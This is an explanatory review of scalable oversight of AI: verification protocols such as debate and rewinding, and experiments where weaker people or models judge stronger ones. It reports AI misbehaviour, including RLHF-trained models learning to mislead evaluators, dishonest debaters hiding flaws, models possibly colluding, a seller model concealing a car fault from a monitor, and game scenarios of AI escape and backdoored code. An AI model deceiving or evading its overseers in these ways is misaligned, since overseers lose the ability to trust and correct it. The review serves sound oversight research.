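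Freivalds' test lets a verifier check a matrix multiplication with far less computation than doing the multiplication takes. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes about a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. If a prover claims that the answer is C, the verifier picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about three million multiplications. The two results always match if C is right, and differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere. After 20 rounds, each with a new random list, the chance of accepting a wrong C is less than one in a million.

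If one of C's million entries is wrong, inspecting 20 random entries would find it with a probability of only 20 in a million. Freivalds' test does better because each round adds up a random half of C's columns, so a single wrong entry affects the result half the time. Pharmacies have no similar method, because opening one package reveals nothing about the next. Interactive proofs get most of their power from mathematical structure that makes a small error show up in many places, and ordinary work often lacks that structure.

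### Debate and the honest opponent

Classical interactive proofs need a complete mathematical description of the task, but AI work often depends on things that have no such description, such as a lawyer's opinion of a clause. Theorists call a source of such judgments an oracle, meaning that it answers questions but nobody can see how it works. The most powerful classical results don't carry over to tasks that use arbitrary oracles.

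Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, solves this problem by adding a second prover to argue the other side. Suppose a model gives a false total for 1,048,576 receipts, and a human judge has time to read one. An opposing model asks for separate totals for the first and second halves. If the two add up to the false total, at least one is false, and the opposing model challenges a false one. After 20 halvings, the models disagree about a single receipt, which the judge reads.

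In a debate, a judge who reads only one receipt can catch a lie about a million receipts if the liar faces a capable, honest opponent. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that, in theory, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. The result holds for any oracle.

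But the guarantee fails without a good opponent. If the first model falsified one receipt and the opponent can't tell which half contains it, the opponent has to guess at every step and will reach the right receipt about once in a million debates. A dishonest opponent can challenge the true half each time. Chen and colleagues therefore list three assumptions behind debate: the models have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful. They add that the last assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

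There is some reason to expect this, because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Developers can also reward models for exposing each other's mistakes. However, theorists have identified the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find. With receipts, the opponent can recalculate each half, but in a long argument about whether a new material is safe, the opponent might be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say which of 200 steps fails.

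Debaters that are copies of one model are equally able, but not necessarily honest. They probably share blind spots, and they might cooperate instead of exposing each other's false claims.

### Doing without the opponent

Chen and colleagues remove the honest opponent by restricting the kind of task. Their main protocols cover robust tasks, in which changing up to a small share ε of the oracle's answers can't change the final result. The simplest version works as follows:

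1. The prover carries out the task and records every question it put to the oracle, along with each answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, so it can't change the record later.
3. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that these answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, puts the same questions to the oracle, and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

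If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be false, because the task is robust. The chance that 2/ε spot checks all miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. With ε at 10%, that takes 20 checks, and 44 checks reduce the chance to below 1%. The number of checks is the same whether the record contains a thousand answers or a billion. This differs from the pharmacy audit because a prover can't change the result with only one false answer.

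Robust tasks are hard to find. Chen and colleagues argue that tasks relying on human judgment should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes. They suggest adding redundancy where it is lacking, for example by asking several people and taking the majority view. That doesn't help when every part of the work has to be right. Suppose a contract has 500 clauses and one bad clause makes it unacceptable. With five readers per clause, there are 2,500 answers, but changing three of them can hide a bad clause. The result is safe against only two changed answers, so ε is 2/2,500 and the protocol needs 2,500 checks, which is more work than having someone read all 500 clauses once.

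Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method works for all tasks involving oracles. If a task's result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier may have to check every answer.

Another of their protocols doesn't need robustness and requires only one question to the oracle. The oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial, a type of formula simple enough that any two different ones agree at very few points. Checking one random point is therefore very likely to expose a false set of answers. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same for a lawyer's judgment.

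All these protocols also assume that the verifier has a description of the task and only lacks the resources to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when people can't describe the task. The pharmacy equivalent would be checking a package when nobody can write the order.

### Rewinding the model

A prover that sees the verifier's questions one at a time could adapt its later lies to the earlier questions. Chen and colleagues prevent this with cryptography. Guan and colleagues instead have the verifier save the prover's state just after it has worked out its answers, which is possible because the prover is an AI model running on a computer. The verifier asks one question, restores the saved state, and asks the next. The model has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adapt.

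This greatly reduces the verifier's work and avoids cryptographic assumptions, which AI-discovered results have put under growing scrutiny. The method still requires a robust task, and the verifier generally has to read and store a full description of the task once before using it.

Guan and colleagues tested how much checking is needed, using a program that recognizes handwritten digits from six visible pixels. The task was to decide whether the program favoured a given digit in most of about 67 million six-pixel views of an image. The verifier consulted the program only about 80 times. For the images used, changing the result would have required changing about 31% of the program's answers. If that many answers were false, the chance that 77 random checks would miss them all is less than one in two trillion.

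The experiment shows that the method runs, but it was hardly necessary for this task. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many glimpses. The protocol becomes useful when a task requires processing the answers further or choosing later questions based on earlier answers. Guan and colleagues also chose robust images and ignored the resources needed to save and restore the model's state.

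Rewinding fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write files, send messages or save notes could leave itself a record of the earlier questions. The verifier therefore has to cut the model off from outside storage and control the computer the model runs on. An AI company might be able to do this for its own models, but a customer using them over the internet could not.

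### When the verifier is a person

The verifier in these protocols is a program that carries out every check correctly, but people make mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for this. A person questions a language model about a fixed claim and runs a check on each answer. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

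1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim if it fails one check, and accepts it only after it passes enough checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit.

The main example is a conference schedule that a model has labeled free of clashes. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as not booking a speaker for two talks at once. If it breaks any of them, an organizer who picks one requirement at random has at least a 1% chance of picking a broken one. If the organizer performs 90% of checks correctly and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad schedule, 332 random checks in a row must pass. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and leave at most a 1% chance of missing a clash, provided that a mistake the first time doesn't make one the second time more likely.

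More checks also make it harder to accept a good schedule, because a mistake in any of them could cause a false alarm. The theory guarantees that a good schedule will be accepted only if every check goes right. With 332 checks at 90% reliability, the chance of that is practically zero. If the organizer performed 99.99% of checks correctly and the model always answered properly, 299 checks would be enough, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule would rise to about 97%.

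Breaking a task into small checks works better when each check reveals more. In another example, Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who multiplies two matrices directly gets it right about 94% of the time and so has a 6.2% chance of accepting a false answer. With the same effort, five rounds of Freivalds' test reduce that chance to 3.3% and still accept a true answer at least 91% of the time. The comparison depends on assumptions about how tiring each method is, which nobody has tested on people.

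The values of q and c must hold whatever the model does, including when it gives accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over people or tasks isn't evidence for such a limit. The pharmacy trials measured only averages, mostly over errors that fillers made by accident or testers planted. To learn more about the worst case, researchers could pay people to look for wrong packages that technicians consistently pass, or train an AI model to look for false answers that a human reviewer accepts. Finding such a package or answer would prove that the worst-case detection rate is low, but a failed search would be weaker evidence that the rate is high, because a more capable opponent might succeed.

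## Experiments in which weaker overseers judge stronger AI

An interactive proof's guarantee depends on how reliably the overseer carries out each check. Researchers have tested real overseers by having people or weaker AI models judge the work of stronger models. The overseers usually missed a large share of the mistakes, and some were less accurate than if they had simply accepted every answer.

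Most of these experiments differ from technician checking in ways that make the overseer's job harder. A technician can check against a reference answer, the approved order, but most AI overseers have none. Some experimenters also tell the AI to deceive, whereas pharmacy errors are accidental. Many experiments report only overall accuracy, which can be high even if the overseer catches no errors, as is also true in pharmacies.

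### Learning from a weak supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a weak AI model could train a stronger one. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and followed three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model on those flawed labels.
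3. They trained the same large model on correct labels instead, to see how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the difference between the two models survived the weak supervision:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model is 60% accurate and the large one reaches 90% when trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's flawed labels, it has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap on language tasks when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues raised the figure to nearly 80% by changing the training to reward the large model for confidence in its own predictions. The large model recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

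The large model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot about the task, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may be easier now than it will be later. Their models learned from text written by people, which included examples of human-level work, and nobody can supply similar examples of superhuman work.

Later researchers kept the three steps, as in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), and looked for the method's limits. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the performance gap recovered fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the main limits to the weak model's own quality and to the training objective. It also warns that a strong model trained too long on weak labels starts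 to learn the errors in those labels.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about checking, because the supervisor never inspects the strong model's work. The supervisor's labelling mistakes are accidental, and the experiments measure accuracy rather than the rate at which errors are detected. Calculating how much of the performance gap was recovered also requires correct answers, which nobody will have for work beyond any expert's ability.

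### Weak models as judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests overseers that do inspect a stronger model's arguments. The Google DeepMind researchers used nine sets of two-answer questions. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it, and with the judge answering alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

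Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of consultancy is easy to beat. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, judges were also more accurate with debate than with neither the debate nor the article. But judges did best when they read the article themselves. On tasks with no hidden article, such as mathematics and logic, weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate.

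In a more realistic version, the consultant chose which answer to defend. It chose the correct answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions without an article and 71% of those with images. The judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right, so their agreement was almost no evidence that its answer was correct.

Overall accuracy hides this failure. If a consultant is right 84% of the time, a judge who always agrees is also 84% accurate but catches no mistakes. A judge who catches half the mistakes but rejects a tenth of the correct answers is 83.6% accurate, yet far more useful as an overseer. Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off. When a second model argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the first model's wrong choices, but also more of its right ones. On the reading tasks, their overall accuracy was lower than with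 the consultant alone.

Zhang and colleagues report that human judges, too, have done better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. However, Kenton and colleagues didn't train their models to win debates. The models had also been trained to be honest, which may have made them unconvincing when they argued for wrong answers.

### How the capability gap changes the odds

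Engels and colleagues used a debate set-up modelled on Kenton's and added three other games. They played many pairs of models against each other and gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They fitted lines showing how these ratings changed with the model's general rating, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points above the Guard's. At that gap, people comparing the two models' answers should prefer the stronger model's about ten times in eleven.

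| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | What greater general ability does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% | Helps the Guard, barely affects the Houdini |
| Mafia | Find and vote out one secret opponent | 13.5% | Helps both, the Guard more |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Helps both, the Houdini more |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Helps the Guard, barely affects the Houdini |

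The four percentages can't be ranked as detection rates on one scale, because the chance of succeeding by guessing differs between the games. A judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time in Debate, which has the highest percentage, while a Guard who acted at random would almost never win the other games.

The estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only about 51% of the time. Extra steps help when they make each contest much easier. When the Houdini has a large enough advantage, a single step is best.

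The 10% estimate for Backdoor Code probably understates detection. In the games, even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. The estimate comes from fitted lines that seem to have been extended beyond the models tested. Stronger Houdinis also won more often because their altered programs were more likely to work. Once a program worked, a stronger Houdini was no more likely to get it past the Guard. However, real attacks may be harder to spot, since Engels and colleagues note that people often found the inserted flaws obvious.

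The debate result may be less encouraging than it seems. Stronger judges did better, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the judges got stronger. The stronger judges might simply have known more of the answers, which would not help on questions beyond their knowledge.

The most useful result for the comparison with pharmacies comes from a toy game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running count and try to be the first to reach 21. Engels and colleagues had models write programs to play it. Once a model was good enough to find the winning strategy, being more capable gave it no further advantage. Skill at product verification may level off in the same way. But the estimates for the four oversight games are based on the assumption that skill never levels off, so they don't cover checks simple enough for the weaker party to master.

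### People checking answers outside their expertise

Recchia and colleagues tested people on questions they were unlikely to answer correctly unaided. In the first of two studies, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The model's answer was wrong on exactly one of each participant's four questions, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

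Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. Copying the model every time would have given them 75%.

The published counts also allow an estimate of the detection rate. Each participant faced one wrong model answer, and participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have failed to accept about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, a false alarm rate of roughly 18%. They doubted wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, so their judgment had some value. But right answers were three times as common, so participants lost more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained.

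Even the 37.5% success rate overstates how well the participants did. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to believe it. In 40 cases, or 21% of the wrong answers, the participant made real progress by drawing out contradictions or combining what the model said in different replies.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading them helped participants when the model was wrong, as a second debater helped Kenton's judges, but it didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

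In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list of research suggestions from GPT-4. Participants with the list were 73% accurate, and those without it were 74% accurate. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent it.

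Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were also 73% accurate. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The group is too small to show that AI advice made the others less accurate, but its results suggest a better way to use human checkers.

Suppose people research each question before seeing the model's answer, and are right 73% of the time whether or not the model is right. They would disagree with 73% of the model's wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. When they agreed with the model, the shared answer would be right 89% of the time. An expert could review only the disagreements, about 38% of the questions. The benefit would be smaller if the questions that fool the model also fool people, and Recchia and colleagues' averages don't show whether they do. The trial of AI help for pharmacists also raised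 the question of when a checker should see the machine's opinion.

A more optimistic result from 2022 also looks weaker now. Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse on factual questions. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can.

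All of these experiments used short questions with one right answer, but people increasingly have to check long pieces of work by AI agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking an agent's work after it had finished. Every participant worked at a large technology firm and had used AI agents before, so people with less experience could well do worse. The study also tested only one agent.

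In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert guides a stronger model as it writes the requirements for a piece of software, because reviewing the finished code would take too much expertise. This resembles clinical review more than product verification. It helps only if the non-expert can recognize a bad requirement, and pharmacists do not delegate the equivalent judgment to technicians.

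### Training can make mistakes more convincing

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human evaluators rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. In theory, this also favours the mistakes that evaluators miss.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the output of models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. None of them knew which version of the model had produced the work.

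After the models were trained, people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more accurate. Wen and colleagues also report how often people accepted wrong answers, which gives the detection rate. On questions about passages, it fell from 59% to 35% with one form of training and from 53% to 30% with another. On programs, it fell by 18 percentage points.

This is direct evidence for the selection effect that theory predicts. Training had selected for work that people approved, so these models' mistakes weren't accidental in the way a pharmacy technician's are. They weren't deliberate either, because nobody told the models to deceive.

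The evaluators lacked time more than knowledge. The passages contained the information they needed, but averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is a lot to read in three minutes. People with more time would probably have caught more errors. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, so the size of the fall may be different with current systems. More capable models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but their mistakes could be harder to find.

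Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on these models' mistakes. Pharmacies that test checkers with planted errors can likewise overestimate how well those checkers catch real ones.

### What sways a judge

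A judge's verdict can also depend on how an AI presents its answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and judged who the culprit was. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical style that exploits a known cognitive bias, though both sides had to argue from the facts of the story.

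The style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If 60% of judges would normally pick the culprit, a shift of that size would raise that to about 69% when the truthful side used the style and lower it to about 51% when the other side did.

The effect might be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also didn't test debates in which both sides use the same style, as two models trained to win probably would. The effects might then cancel out. Even so, the experiment shows that a judge can reward style, although debate is supposed to favour the truth.

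AI judges have similar weaknesses. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models and found that, on average, they rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than ordinary ones. When judges were shown wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect", they accepted more than a third of them if an explanation was added, compared with 10% if empty text was added instead.

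This matters because AI systems routinely explain their work, and readers usually want them to, whereas a pharmacy package comes with no argument that its contents are right. An overseer could judge the answer before reading the explanation, but for a long proof or a large program, the explanation may be the only practical way to understand the work.

Other people's opinions can sway AI judges as well. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed 11% of judges' initially correct verdicts. A company that shows human reviewers' comments to its AI reviewer may therefore get those reviewers' opinions back instead of an independent check.

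*Jagged Judges* (2026) challenged AI judges' verdicts and found that, at most levels of pressure, between 56% and 63% of the resulting changes were away from the right answer. The paper concludes that challenging a judge nearly always makes it less accurate. But the changes may still help identify wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time on questions with two answers. If it changed its mind at random, 75% of the changes would be from right to wrong. If only 60% are, its wrong verdicts are twice as likely to change as its right ones. An overseer could keep the original verdict but send the case to someone else whenever the judge wavers.

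### Do different models catch each other's mistakes?

A company that uses one model to check another has to decide whether the checker should be stronger or just different. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared pairs drawn from seven fairly small models. One model answered a question, and the study measured how low a probability the other model assigned to each word of the answer, on the theory that a surprising answer is more likely to be wrong.

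They scored this signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC combines detection and false alarms, and it doesn't depend on how common mistakes are.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the signal averaged 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The size of the accuracy gap between the two models made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of the same size but different families. Models from different developers seem to make different confident mistakes on such questions, and an independent second check depends on that difference.

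On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, a stronger checker did help. The average score was 0.78 for pairs with a large gap in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. Detecting a wrong date requires knowing the right one, and two models of similar ability may lack the same facts. One pair with nearly equal accuracy scored 0.42, which means wrong answers looked less suspicious than right ones.

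Models of the same size can differ in ability. In the best same-size pair on MMLU, the answering model was 56% accurate and the checker 72%. Gorbett and Jana included no pair in which the checker was weaker than the model it checked. Their results support using a different model as a checker, but they are not direct evidence that a weaker model can oversee a stronger one.

If the suspicion scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a checker that scores 0.73 and rejects 5% of right answers would catch only about 21% of wrong ones. Even the best same-size pair, at 0.90, would catch only about 55%. A company could use a signal like this to decide which answers to examine first, but not to approve the rest without examining them.

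Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers often worked better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this scored 0.90, while the surprise signal scored 0.62. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was right scored barely above chance on MMLU. Solving the problem again takes more computation, and a weaker overseer may not be able to do it.

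Using a model to check its own work is even riskier. Kenton and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024) on self-preference bias, a model's tendency when judging to favor its own output over that of other models. A model will probably approve an approach that it would use itself. If so, checking its work with a second copy adds little, like having a second technician copy the first one's verdict.

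This favouritism may extend to related models. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers speculated that the judges favoured their own family's style. Choosing a checker from another developer avoids the most obvious form of this problem, but it doesn't remove mistakes that both models learned from the same sources.

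### A small monitor and a dishonest seller

The weakest overseer in these experiments had the unusual advantage of seeing the private reasoning of the model it monitored. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), one AI model tried to sell a used car to another. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and had instructions to hide it. A small monitoring model with about two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) read the seller's reasoning and its messages to the buyer, and warned the buyer whenever the two didn't match. Some of the sellers had more than 100 times as many parameters.

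The monitor only had to compare the seller's reasoning with its statements, much as a technician compares a package with an order, so it didn't need to know anything about cars. Buyers walked away more often when they received warnings, but weaker buyers often accepted bad deals even after a warning, so catching a problem wasn't enough. Pharmacists in the trial of AI help made a similar mistake when they overruled correct warnings about wrong packages.

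Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of the monitor's warnings by hand to see how many were justified. They didn't check the messages that the monitor let pass, so they can't say what share of the deception it caught. To estimate that share, they would also have needed to check a sample of messages without warnings. Pharmacy audits of approved packages have the opposite limitation, because they reveal missed errors but not false alarms.

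The seller's reasoning is also a less trustworthy reference than a pharmacist's order, because the supervised system writes it. One seller changed its behaviour after learning that a monitor might read its reasoning, but it still concealed the fault. This kind of monitor works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what the model will do.

The sellers were instructed to conceal the fault, so the experiment can't measure how often a model would deceive unprompted. Coffey and colleagues cite a related danger that Yang and colleagues found in weak-to-strong training, where strong models appeared to behave well in areas their weak supervisors understood but misbehaved in areas the supervisors didn't. The problem grew as the capability gap widened.

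### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Did the overseer have a reference answer? | Where did the mistakes come from? | Was detection measured separately? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | No | The weak supervisor's accidental errors | No | About half the performance gap recovered on language tasks |
| Kenton and colleagues | No, except when judges read the article | Assigned wrong answers, or the model's own | Yes, when the model chose its answer | A second debater exposed more wrong choices |
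| Engels and colleagues | No | Deliberate, on instruction | Partly, for hidden flaws in code | 9.4% to 51.7% success at a 400-point gap |
| Recchia and colleagues | No | Accidental | Yes, results split by whether the model was right | People scored 71%, the model alone 75% |
| Wen and colleagues | No, but some had the source passage | Unintended, but favoured by training | Yes | Detection fell by 18 to 24 points |
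| Liu and colleagues | No | Deliberate, one side always defended a false answer | No, the main measure was the shift in verdicts | Style moved verdicts by 8.6 points |
| *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* | No | Wrong answers, some with persuasive explanations | Yes | Rejection of wrong answers fell by about 13 points |
| Gorbett and Jana | No | Accidental | Yes, combined with false alarms | AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU |
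| Coffey and colleagues | In effect, the seller's private reasoning | Deliberate, on instruction | No, only warnings were checked | Warned buyers walked away more often |

None of these overseers had anything as dependable as a pharmacist's approved order. The nearest equivalent was the article in Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, and every judge did best when it could read the article directly. This is weak support for the idea that technicians do well because of the order, since the AI experiments differ from pharmacy checking in many other ways.

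A direct test would have two groups of non-experts check the same AI-written work. Both groups would see the original request, but only one would also get a specification approved by an expert. The work would include accidental mistakes and mistakes made by a model trained to get them past reviewers. If the group with the specification caught more of both kinds without raising many more false alarms, AI developers would have a good reason to copy the pharmacy's division of labour. If the specification helped only with accidental mistakes, the pharmacy evidence would be a poor guide to overseeing a system that might deceive.

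Such a test should also make mistakes rare. A quarter of the answers Recchia and colleagues' participants saw were wrong, and in a debate one side is always wrong. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the same checkers could do worse on a system that errs once in 500 tasks.

Field data would be better still, but there is little to collect. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Companies do have people and models review AI-written work, and they could audit those reviews as pharmacies audit technicians. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, argues that someone has to establish how reliable human oversight is. Until companies publish detection rates for their reviewers, a person's approval of an AI's work is weak evidence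 that the work is right.
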